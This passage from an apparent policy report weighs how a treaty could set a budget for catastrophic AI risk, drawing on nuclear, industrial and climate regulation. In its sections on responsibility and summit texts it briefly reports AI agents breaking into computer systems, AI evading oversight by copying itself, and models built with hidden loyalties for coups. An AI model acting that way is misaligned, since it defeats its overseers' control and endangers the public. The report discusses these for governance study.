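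The risks allowed in each tier also add up. ONR calculates that a facility at the upper level in every band would carry a fatality risk of three in 10,000 a year, before allowing for wind and weather, and only one in 10,000 would come from the highest band. For people on the site, ONR originally meant each ceiling to cover all the accidents in a band together. It realised that this was almost ten times more demanding than its other guidance, so it applied the ceiling to each accident separately instead. A treaty that didn't specify which method it used could be read in two ways, one ten times stricter than the other.

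These doses are for one person. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, ONR has a separate upper level of one in 100,000 a year for the whole site and a lower level of one in ten million a year. The upper level matches the conclusion of a 1990 report on the proposed Hinkley Point C power station.

Before 2006, the equivalent target limited the release of two radioactive substances. The regulator had chosen the quantities by predicting how many cancer deaths they would cause, but the link between releases and deaths proved hard to establish, and at some sites other substances were the main danger. Research failed to solve these problems, so the regulator switched to counting deaths. This history is a reason to doubt the case for limiting training compute because it is easy to count. The regulator also had to decide which deaths to count, since radiation can cause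 cancers decades later and in other countries. ONR stops counting after 100 years and includes only people in the United Kingdom. A global treaty could hardly count deaths in only one country, but it would need a cut-off date or some other rule about future people.

In July 2026 ONR opened a consultation on a new edition of the *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The draft keeps these frequencies, but ONR (2026) explains in its consultation document that "risk indicators" will replace "numerical targets". ONR expects to publish the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

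The draft also requires operators to show that they have "practically eliminated" large or early releases of radiation, meaning that such a release is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely. They have to use engineering arguments as well as probabilities. An AI treaty could apply the same requirement to its highest tier, where nobody should trust a low probability estimate on its own.

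American nuclear regulators use a simpler two-tier system. Behrens and Özcan report that the limit for a large radioactive release is one in a million per reactor-year, a hundred times stricter than the limit for damage to the reactor core.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

The best-known British limit on large accidents comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most industrial workplaces. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE proposes regarding the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex.

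HSE developed its criteria with F-N curves, but it took the tolerable level of risk from a political decision about Canvey Island, a populated island in the Thames with several hazardous plants. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE acknowledges that F-N curves have drawbacks, but calls them helpful "in the absence of much else".

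In the late 1980s the Netherlands adopted a sliding limit for hazardous plants that falls with the square of the death toll:

F(N) ≤ 0.001/N² a year

The Dutch criterion allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, with 100 or more once in ten million years, and with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. It later became a guide value that local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons. For 50 or more deaths, the limit is one in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British criterion. The two aren't directly equivalent, because the British figure marks the edge of what is intolerable and companies must reduce risks further where that is reasonably practicable. Still, such a large gap between neighbouring countries with similar industries gives little reason to think there is a correct answer for AI negotiators to copy.

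The Dutch formula includes what specialists call extra aversion to large accidents. If a is 1, the formula allows the same number of expected deaths from each tenfold range of death tolls (50 to 500, 500 to 5,000 and so on). If a is 2, it allows each range only a tenth as many expected deaths as the range below it, so a death in a large accident counts for more than a death in a small one.

The official justifications mostly appeal to how society sees such accidents. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, quotes legal advice that decisions about safety measures should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", because risk must be assessed in its social context. *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012), by the consultancy Primatech, notes that people usually find one accident with ten deaths less tolerable than ten accidents with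 one death each. It compares plane crashes with car crashes, which kill far more people every year but get much less publicity.

A practical argument for extra aversion to large disasters is that a large enough one overwhelms hospitals and kills the people who would have repaired the damage, so the harm per victim goes up. This is a good reason for extra aversion to a catastrophe that civilisation might not survive, but a weaker reason to treat 500 deaths as more than ten times as bad as 50.

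Extra aversion to large accidents can lead to more deaths overall. If the same money could prevent either ten expected deaths in small accidents or five in large ones, a rule with enough aversion would choose the five. The families of people who die in small accidents might reasonably ask why their relatives counted for less.

Public concern also depends on much more than the number of deaths. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government introduced licensing for adventure activities. The historic risk was low, and HSE notes that formal licensing was normally reserved for activities such as running nuclear installations. If regulators want to reflect public reaction, they can sometimes have to give four deaths more weight than fifty. Public reaction may even count against giving extra weight to the very largest disasters, since most participants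 in Schubert and colleagues' experiments saw a greater difference between no deaths and 80% of humanity dying than between 80% and everyone dying.

A more technical objection is that separate limits for different death tolls can be inconsistent. Suppose one plan carries 1.5 times the permitted risk of an accident with 100 deaths, another carries 1.5 times the permitted risk of an accident with 10,000 deaths, and neither carries the other's risk. Both plans break the rule. If a government tosses a coin to choose between them, each risk before the toss is only 0.75 times its limit, so the coin toss complies even though it is certain to select a plan that doesn't. A weighted index avoids this, because if both plans are above its limit, their average is too.

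Regulators don't necessarily enforce these limits as strictly as the formulas suggest. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks, where the concern is the total number of people who could die, not the danger to any one of them. Under this policy, companies should try to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily.

### From 50 deaths to eight billion

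HSE's criterion gives a frequency for only one death toll, 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. We can extend it to AI catastrophes with a sliding limit that passes through that point. If the limit on the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people is C/N^a, then C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, when a is 1, and 50² × 1/5,000, or 0.5, when a is 2.

| Deaths | Yearly limit if a = 1 | Yearly limit if a = 2 |
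|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in a trillion | 1 in 128 billion billion |

Even without extra aversion, the limit for extinction is one in 800 billion a year, which is too low for any conceivable safety test to show that the world had met it. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, so its natural risk of extinction is several hundred thousand times higher than the limit. The limit is also at least 800 times stricter than Russell's proposal, if his figure is a yearly rate. The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction through AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 40 million times higher than the limit.

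The British rule was never meant to apply to the whole world, so this calculation is poor evidence that AI is extremely unsafe by ordinary industrial standards. A government might still draw that conclusion from it, and the conclusion could be true.

The rule covers the plants that one company controls in one location, or a single pipeline or railway line. As with the American limit for reactors, the total risk grows with the number of sites, so a country with 500 sites at the limit would average one accident with 50 or more deaths about every ten years. Applying HSE's criterion to AI as a whole would allow the entire technology only as much risk as one chemical complex. With a equal to 1, the line from 50 deaths to eight billion allows only about 0.2 expected deaths a year worldwide, a limit that electricity and road transport would both exceed.

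Treating each AI company or model as a separate site would have the opposite problem. The total allowance would grow with every new developer, although all of them put the same eight billion people at risk of extinction. Separate limits make some sense for two chemical plants a hundred miles apart, because they endanger different neighbours.

A chemical plant also can't kill many more people than live near it, so the far end of the line has no practical effect in industrial safety, and nobody had to consider whether the numbers there were reasonable. HSE warns that its criteria may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. It also intended the limit particularly for accidents where there is some choice about accepting the hazard, such as a chemical site next to a housing estate, where a government can refuse to build the houses. A government has no similar option of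 keeping its citizens out of range of an event that causes human extinction.

Negotiators could drop the British figure and choose their own limits at both ends. Suppose they allow a 50-death event once in twenty years and an extinction risk of 0.01% per decade. The line between those two points has an a of only about 0.45, so it is much more tolerant of large disasters than a neutral rule, even though many people would call the extinction limit strict. It allows 2.5 expected deaths a year from events with exactly 50 deaths, and 80,000 a year from extinction. This doesn't prove that 0.01% is too high, but it makes clear to the parties how much more expected harm they are accepting from extinction than from 50-death events.

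### What goes into the index

The index makes the same comparison directly, by multiplying each probability by its weight. For the four invented risks, it gives these results:

| Deaths | Chance in ten years | Expected deaths | Share of index | Share if extinction counts 1,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 0.0003% | Almost 0% |
| 2 million | 3% | 60,000 | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| 1 billion | 0.3% | 3 million | 27% | 0.04% |
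| 8 billion | 0.1% | 8 million | 72% | 99.96% |

If the weights are simply death tolls, extinction accounts for about 72% of the total even though it is the least likely event. Counting the future lives that extinction would prevent might multiply its weight by 1,000 or far more. The index would then in effect be a budget for extinction risk alone, because eliminating the other three risks would lower the total by less than 0.1%.

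This makes the result depend on the probability that people know least about. With ordinary death tolls, extinction would make up 21% of the index if its probability were 0.01%, and 96% if it were 1%. Both probabilities are well within the range of published estimates. Governments could most easily check the 30% risk of an event with 100 deaths against experience, but that risk has almost no effect on the total.

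The economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same kind of weighting to a different question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He uses the value that American agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, and still 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

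Future generations have a weight of zero in those calculations, but Jones includes a separate term for them that readers can set to the value they think is right. A positive value raises the recommended spending. Negotiators could likewise publish the index with and without future lives, so that disagreements about ethics aren't mistaken for disagreements about risk.

His model also accounts for whether spending reduces the risk, which the index leaves out. If the extinction risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero. A large share of the index shows where most of the weighted harm is, but that doesn't mean the next dollar should go there.

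### Should the parties be able to trade one risk for another?

An index allows trades between tiers, some of which look terrible. In the example with ordinary death tolls, lowering the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.09% reduces expected deaths by 800,000. The parties could then let the chance of the two-million-death event rise from 3% to 43% without increasing the total.

If the figures were accurate, this trade would be easier to defend than it looks, because it would be expected to save as many lives as it lost. Refusing all such trades also has a drawback, because governments with separate limits might spend heavily to get small incidents just under their limit while a much cheaper measure against extinction went unfunded.

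But nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of extinction. Informed forecasters disagree about that probability by a factor of a hundred or more. A government could commission a slightly more optimistic estimate and use the supposed reduction in extinction risk to excuse a large, real increase in the risk of a pandemic.

Averaging over time could similarly be used to justify a period of heightened risk. ONR's 2026 draft tells inspectors that operators shouldn't justify such a period solely by averaging its risk over a longer one. A developer could use the same argument to defend a dangerous six-month training run, so a treaty that limits average risk over one or ten years would need a rule against it.

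HSE combines limits with trade-offs. Above an upper limit, a risk is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. Below that limit, regulators compare the costs and benefits of reducing it further. An AI budget could set a ceiling for each severity tier and use the index only to decide which risk to reduce next once all were below their ceilings. The parties would have to negotiate more numbers, but a doubtful improvement in one tier could no longer justify exceeding the ceiling in another. This seems the best available design, at least while estimates of extinction risk remain so uncertain.

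Some people would reject any ceiling above zero on the probability of extinction. HSE believes that society regards some hazards as unacceptable because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood". Someone who puts extinction in that category would want to ban any technology that could cause it rather than negotiate a ceiling.

### Outcomes without a death count

Permanent disempowerment could happen without any deaths, so it can't be plotted on an F-N curve. To include it in an index, the parties would have to decide how many deaths it is equivalent to. Regulators already do this for lesser harms. HSE, for example, often values preventing a major injury by comparing how society rates that risk with how it rates the risk of death. People can draw on experience of injury and death to make that comparison, but nobody has experienced a permanent loss of control over humanity's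 future. HSE also notes that there are no generally agreed weights for the fear of irreversible effects on future generations, and those effects are a large part of what makes disempowerment bad.

Suppose we add a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment to the four invented risks. Its share of the index depends almost entirely on the equivalent that the parties choose:

| Disempowerment counts as | Added to the index | Share of the new total |
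|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 100 million deaths | 1 million | 8% |
| 8 billion deaths | 80 million | 88% |

People have suggested weights across much of this range. The MIT Delphi study put permanent authoritarian rule in the same category as events with just over a million deaths, but suggested that 100 million might be closer. Someone who regards disempowerment as an existential catastrophe could choose eight billion or more. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that people can't quantify, and disempowerment is a clear example. Whoever chose the number of deaths to treat as equivalent to disempowerment would effectively decide whether the budget was about disempowerment at all.

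Setting a separate ceiling for each catastrophe avoids converting their severities to a common scale. The parties could limit the risk of extinction to 0.1% and the risk of permanent disempowerment to 0.1% without agreeing that the two are equally bad. Together, the two ceilings would allow a total risk of up to 0.2%. A joint ceiling of 0.1% would be stricter, but it would let the parties accept more risk of extinction in exchange for less risk of disempowerment. Anyone who considers survival more important would find that trade hard to accept.

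Even a separate ceiling needs a probability, and for a gradual loss of influence there may be no agreed event whose probability could be estimated. HSE has a similar problem with harmful substances at work, because it can be difficult to relate exposure over many years to the probability of a disease. It instead uses exposure limits that aren't expressed as probabilities of harm. A treaty could similarly limit how many essential public services fail regular tests of whether they can run without AI.

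Such a limit would be much easier to monitor, but its connection to the outcome people fear might be weak, as it was for the old limits on radioactive releases. Koessler and colleagues describe the same trade-off for AI risk thresholds in general. The likelihood of a potentially harmful event is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of the harm itself, but deciding where to set the limit is harder. A country that can't collect its taxes without AI has clearly lost something, but no existing safety standard specifies how many such services it could lose before its people had permanently lost control.

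## Which actors appear responsible under each definition?

The choice of target event affects who would have to reduce the risk once the parties have agreed on a limit. A budget for loss of control would probably put most of the work on a few AI companies and the states that host them, while a budget for global catastrophes would also involve armies and power companies. The MIT Delphi study suggests that the choice matters less than one might expect, because its experts held AI developers and governments highly responsible for almost every risk.

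"Responsible" can also mean that an actor helps to cause a catastrophe, is able to prevent it, or has a legal duty to act. Suppose a terrorist gets help from a chatbot and orders the DNA for a virus. The company that receives the order had no part in building the chatbot, but it can stop the attack by refusing to fill it. Whether the law requires the company to check what customers order depends on the country.

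### Loss of control

The companies that train and run the most capable AI systems are the most likely to lose control of them, and few organisations have enough computing power to train and run such systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 500 machines. The United States hosted about 75% of their total performance and China about 15%. Companies owned 80% of that performance, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's total. The incidents so far fit the same pattern, since the agents that broke into hundreds of computer systems in 2026 came from four American companies.

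More actors could prevent a loss of control than could cause one. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could therefore slow frontier AI development a good deal by restricting exports, although no leading developer is based in the Netherlands.

The list of possible causes also grows if open-weight models are close behind the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, on an index of general ability. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about a year. If systems become dangerous at a certain level of ability and the lag is three months, a budget for loss of control would concern only a few companies for those three months. After that, it would also concern anyone with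 enough hardware to run such a system.

### Mass-casualty misuse

The attackers are the main cause of an attack, but they won't be parties to a treaty. The next candidates for responsibility are the developers whose models help the attackers. Publishers of open-weight models have the least control after release, because they can't withdraw a model or see what people do with it.

They can do more beforehand. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject through 10,000 steps of further training. It could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so the method doesn't stop an attacker who already has the right documents.

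Closed services can also be misused. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Anthropic could detect the campaign and close the accounts, which nobody could have done if the model had been running on the attackers' own computers.

Under a misuse budget, some companies outside the AI industry also appear responsible, such as DNA suppliers, which use software to screen orders. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that this software often missed them. The team and the software's makers then improved the programs, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. For biological attacks, tightening DNA screening may be cheaper than making every chatbot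 refuse every dangerous question, and it works whichever model the attacker used.

### Permanent rule by a few people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. Rulers could replace their soldiers with machines. Company leaders could build hidden loyalties into models that the government later buys, or keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

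The main suspects are therefore the governments and companies that would negotiate the budget. Courts, legislatures and employees could help to prevent a coup, but few of them would take part in the negotiations. A legal duty also offers less protection than usual, because people who succeed in a coup can change the law.

When power passes gradually to AI systems, every ministry and firm that hands over decisions contributes to the cause. Saeri and colleagues, who ran the Delphi study, argue that developers' safety teams can't solve such problems with safeguards on models, and that the problems belong to areas of government such as competition policy and labour protection.

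### Global catastrophe and extinction

If the target event covers any global catastrophe, militaries, infrastructure operators and deployers (the organisations that put AI systems to use) also appear responsible. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies build the systems, but commanders decide what to connect them to. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment no AI company could have made for them.

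Infrastructure operators matter partly because they can limit the damage from AI cyberattacks. One expert in the Delphi study compared these attacks to earthquakes, which people can't stop but can prepare for by learning to rebuild. On that view, a power company that can restore the grid by hand reduces the risk of catastrophe even if it never prevents an attack.

Responsibility is harder to assign under the extinction definition, which specifies how severe the catastrophe is but not what causes it. Someone who expects an AI takeover will hold frontier developers responsible, while someone who expects an engineered pandemic will also include open-weight publishers and DNA suppliers. Two governments could therefore agree on an extinction budget but disagree about who has to act.

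| Target event | Who might cause it | Who else could prevent it | Who has a legal duty now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Frontier developers, and later anyone running comparable open-weight models | Host states, chip and cloud suppliers | Large developers, under some state laws and EU rules |
| Mass-casualty misuse | Attackers, and developers whose models help them | Suppliers of DNA and chemicals, police | Attackers under criminal law, large developers as above |
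| Permanent rule by a few | Political, military and company leaders | Courts, legislatures, soldiers, employees | Officials under constitutions |
| Gradual transfer of power | Anyone who hands decisions to AI, and the developers who sell it | Legislatures, competition and labour regulators | Almost nobody |
| Any global catastrophe | All of the above, plus militaries, infrastructure operators and deployers | All of the above | Varies by industry, with wide exemptions for militaries |
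| Extinction | Depends on the expected route | Depends on the expected route | Depends on the expected route |

### How the Delphi experts assigned responsibility

Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of the 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, providers of computing infrastructure or data, "governance actors" such as governments and standards bodies, users, and people whom AI affects indirectly.

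The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and gave governance actors the same for most risks. They usually gave affected people a median of 2 or 3, although they considered affected people and users the most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, calls this a responsibility gap. It notes that the same gap exists in aviation and medicines, where passengers and patients face the danger and engineers and regulators have to prevent it.

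The developers' ratings mostly didn't fall for risks such as unemployment or the centralisation of power, which suggests that the target event doesn't greatly change who is responsible. Saeri and colleagues' explanation is that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard on the model can reduce several risks at once. They add that deployers and users may act too late or on too small a scale.

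*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an older survey of experts, also found that the same measures would help with different dangers. The most popular measures won over 60% agreement in all four risk areas it covered. The experts stressed outside scrutiny, testing in advance and transparency, which all depend heavily on developers.

This evidence is good enough to reject the idea that a broader definition could let developers escape responsibility, but it is much weaker evidence that the definition makes no difference, because the Delphi study could miss several kinds of change.

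Each actor is rated separately, so if a second actor becomes important, it can also get a 5 without lowering the developer's 5. The argument about broader definitions is mostly that they add actors, and several of those actors weren't on the list. Militaries appear in the study only as part of a sector that AI might harm, and DNA suppliers don't appear at all. Publishers of open-weight models are in the same category as companies that keep their models private.

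The panel also gave a single rating for responsibility, which Saeri and colleagues defined as a combination of obligation (whether the actor should lead), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (whether it contributes to the harm). Suppose an expert would give a developer 5 for all three in the case of misaligned AI. For weapons, the same expert might give 5 for obligation and capability but only 2 for causal influence, because a terrorist causes most of the harm. The average would fall from 5 to 4, so a large change in who causes the harm would look like a small change in responsibility.

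The low ratings for users suggest that many experts thought mainly about prevention. Under the study's definitions, a terrorist who uses a chatbot in an attack is a user, and contributes more to the attack than anyone else. But the experts were rating who should address the risk, and it makes little sense to give a terrorist that responsibility.

Two smaller problems affect comparisons between risks. Different experts rated different risks, so a difference between two medians may reflect who answered. Of the 227 panellists who gave their type of employer, 12 worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies, so nearly all of the experts were assigning the main responsibility to somebody else. They may well be right, but a panel of developers might have assigned more responsibility to deployers.

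### Where individual experts disagreed

The study's supplement prints some of the experts' written reasons, in which experts assign responsibility to different actors for different risks. These individual comments can't show how the panel's ratings changed.

| Risk | Whom the expert emphasised | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Governance actors | Only they can efficiently calm a race between developers or states |
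| Weapons and cyberattacks | Deployers | They run the networks and respond to incidents |
| Dangerous capabilities | Developers of specialised biology models | They are uniquely placed to reduce the danger from their own models |
| Loss of human agency | Users, in one comment | They choose what to delegate |
| Loss of human agency | General-purpose developers, in another | Their design decides how much autonomy people keep |
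| Inequality and unemployment | Employers that adopt AI | They decide what happens to the jobs |

The comment on employment compares AI developers to makers of solar panels, whom nobody expects to look after redundant coal miners. If that comparison holds, developers escape much of the responsibility for gradual disempowerment. But solar panels don't take over unions, government ministries and newspapers, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear AI will do.

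An expert on fraud rated governance actors as only minimally responsible for AI risks. The expert compared holding them responsible to holding judges responsible for crimes, when a judge's job is to hold the criminal to account. Another panellist thought governments had even more responsibility than companies because protecting the public is ultimately the government's job. The two could agree on every fact and still give different ratings, because the first seems to have rated actors on whether they cause the risks and the second on whether they have a duty to protect people from them.

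Saeri and colleagues recognise that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, and that more data won't settle it. They give the example of whether infrastructure providers should be held responsible for harm that arises when many AI agents interact. The answer depends on how much weight people give to distant causes compared with immediate ones.

Existing rules divide duties differently from the panel. MIT's *AI Governance Map* found that governance documents target AI developers and deployers almost equally often, and took this to mean that governments see the two as comparably responsible. MIT used a language model to sort about 1,000 documents by who proposes a measure, who must comply, and who enforces and monitors it. The count gives a rule about a hospital's chatbot the same weight as a law on frontier models, so it doesn't show who has the heavier duties. But it suggests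 that deployers now have more legal responsibility than a budget for loss of control would give them.

### How climate metrics change national shares

Climate negotiators have argued for decades about how to measure each country's contribution to warming. Methane causes much more warming per tonne than carbon dioxide, but most of it breaks down within a couple of decades. The standard metric, GWP100, compares the two gases' effects over a century and counts a tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over twenty years, the figure is above 80. Countries with many cattle or leaking gas wells therefore have a larger share of the total when the same emissions are measured over the shorter period.

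A newer metric called GWP* tracks warming more closely by looking at changes in methane emissions. In one version of the formula, where E is a country's methane emissions in tonnes,

CO₂-equivalent = 28 × (4 × E now − 3.75 × E twenty years ago)

Two hypothetical countries each emit a million tonnes of methane a year. The rich one has emitted that amount for decades, while the poor one emitted half as much twenty years ago.

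| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| GWP100, million tonnes | 28 | 28 |
| Share of the two countries' total | 50% | 50% |
| GWP*, million tonnes | 7 | 59.5 |
| Share of the two countries' total | 11% | 89% |

If the rich country had instead cut its methane emissions from 1.2 million tonnes to one million, its figure under GWP* would be minus 14 million. It would appear to be cooling the planet even though it emitted the same amount of methane as its neighbour.

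The new metric, GWP*, correctly treats a steady flow of methane as adding little further warming, because old methane disappears about as fast as new methane arrives. But Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional Unfairness When Applying New Greenhouse Gas Emissions Metrics at Country Level*, point out that applying it to single countries excuses those with high past emissions from responsibility for the warming they keep in place. They calculated that a country's apparent emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide could vary by more than a factor of ten depending on the fairness rule used with the metric, especially in big methane emitters such as New Zealand. They recommend using GWP* only for the world as a whole.

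An AI budget could have the same problem if the parties measured risk against a recent baseline. If they counted only the risk that each developer added after 2026, a company whose models were already dangerous that year would not have to account for that existing risk, while a newcomer that reached the same level in 2028 would have to account for all of it. This could happen even if the global total were accurate.

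A country's share of emissions also depends on which emissions are counted and over what period. Official national totals cover what a country emits on its own territory. If they instead covered the emissions from making the goods its people consume, wherever those goods are made, China's total would fall by roughly a tenth and Britain's would rise by more than a third. The United States produces about an eighth of today's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but has produced about a quarter of the total since 1750.

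Similar choices exist for AI. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. If engineers in California use it to train a model and a bank in Germany loses control of an agent based on that model, the risk could count towards the United Arab Emirates, the United States or Germany. For an open-weight model, the parties would also have to decide whether to count the risk in the year of publication or in each year people use the model.

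As with the temperature target, the comparison is limited because countries can measure emissions, while the parties to an AI budget would have to estimate each actor's contribution.

### Three countries with different shares

In an invented world, country A hosts the companies with the most capable closed models. Companies in country B publish open-weight models. Country C builds no models but uses AI throughout its army and power grid. At most one catastrophe will happen over the next decade, and analysts have by some method divided the risk among the three countries. The entries are percentage points.

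| Target event | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mass-casualty misuse | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| War or infrastructure failure | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Any of these | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 10 |

A is responsible for 70% of the risk of losing control and C for 10%. For war and infrastructure failure, these shares are reversed. B has the largest share of the misuse risk and, because misuse is the most likely event, of the combined risk too.

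Suppose the parties agree to halve the risk, each making cuts in proportion to its share. Under a loss-of-control budget, A has to remove 0.35 points of loss-of-control risk. Under the combined budget, it has to remove 1.05 points of any kind of risk. A could make almost all of this larger cut by eliminating the misuse of its models, and barely reduce its loss-of-control risk, even though it is the main source of that risk.

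These are shares of causation, and the shares of prevention could be different. Suppose B depends on chips from A, and A could remove 2.5 of B's 3.5 points of misuse risk by refusing to sell them. If A also removed the one point from its own models, it would prevent 70% of the misuse risk, though it causes only 20%. B could also prevent 70% by keeping its models private. These shares add up to 140% because either country could remove the same 2.5 points, so we can't use shares of prevention to divide a budget as we can with shares of causation.

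Legal responsibility might match neither. If only country A has a safety law for AI developers, only its companies have a legal duty to prevent misuse, although most of the risk comes from B.

### Who would favour which definition?

If each country wanted only to minimize its share of the blame, A would argue for a budget on war and infrastructure failure, B would resist one on misuse, and C would want the treaty to focus on loss of control or misuse. But the countries might care more about how much risk they would have to cut than about their share. A has a much smaller share of misuse than of loss of control, but halving misuse would require it to remove 0.5 points, compared with 0.35 for halving loss of control.

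The clearest real evidence comes from climate policy. About half of New Zealand's emissions come from farming, and much of that is methane from cattle and sheep. Farming groups campaigned for a methane target based on additional warming. In October 2025, partly on those grounds, the government announced that it would lower its 2050 methane target from a 24–47% cut below 2017 levels to a 14–24% cut. The independent Climate Change Commission had recommended a higher target.

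AI companies have made arguments that suit their position, though not necessarily about a risk budget. Mark Zuckerberg's *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) defended Meta's practice of publishing its models' parameters. He classed most of the worst scenarios as unintentional harm, where he thought open models would be safer because more people can examine them. For deliberate misuse, he proposed asking whether a model helps more than a search engine does. Both choices make open-weight publishers look less responsible for harm. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

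OpenAI kept its leading models closed. In March 2025 it told the US government that DeepSeek, a Chinese publisher of open-weight models, was state-controlled, and recommended that allied countries ban Chinese models that create security risks. This position would suit a closed developer, though OpenAI published open-weight models five months later. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI companies, has argued that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. That would put most of the responsibility on users and deployers.

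Governments have done something similar for their armies. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI risk budget with the same exemption would leave out much of what C does in the example.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, even though their companies are among the most likely causes of an AI takeover. Critics reply that talk of extinction makes the technology sound powerful and encourages rules that only large companies can afford to follow. That may partly explain why the executives signed. But warning about their own products has also brought them a great deal of regulation and public suspicion, so simple self-interest doesn't predict their behaviour very well.

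A convenient argument can still be a good one. Zuckerberg's comparison with search engines is close to the baseline that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggested a year later, and the academics who led that report weren't selling a model.

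## Which event could states agree on and monitor?

Governments have come closest to agreeing on mass-casualty misuse and loss of control. Several international texts since 2023 cover both, but none sets the level of harm that a budget would need. Governments would also have to monitor the risk, which is hardest for the worst events because there are no past cases to count.

### Harms named in international texts

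In November 2023, 28 governments and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* lists the United States and China among them. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Ministers were more specific at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They named AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. The United States signed the statement, but China did not. Sixteen companies separately promised to define when severe risks would become intolerable, though each could choose its own threshold.

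Later summits covered more subjects and committed governments to less. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued at a summit in Paris and published by Canada's Prime Minister's Office, prioritizes access, jobs and energy use. A year later in Delhi, 86 countries signed a statement with no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States signed the Delhi statement, although the head of its delegation had just said that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

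Governments returned to discussing severe harms in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into real computer systems. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. They want governments to meet when AI systems reach certain levels of ability, but they left those levels to be negotiated later, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

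On 25 September the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. According to Axios and the Express Tribune, the Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two sides may not have the same danger in mind. Four days later, Donald Trump and six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord involves internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These are ways of managing risk and could apply to almost any harm.

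The Paris declaration of November 2026 comes closer to a target event. It promises early warnings about "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories will also test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and will test for loss of control. The US treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the US didn't sign.

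| Text or proposal | Harm | Number | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Serious or catastrophic harm, deliberate or not | None | Both signed |
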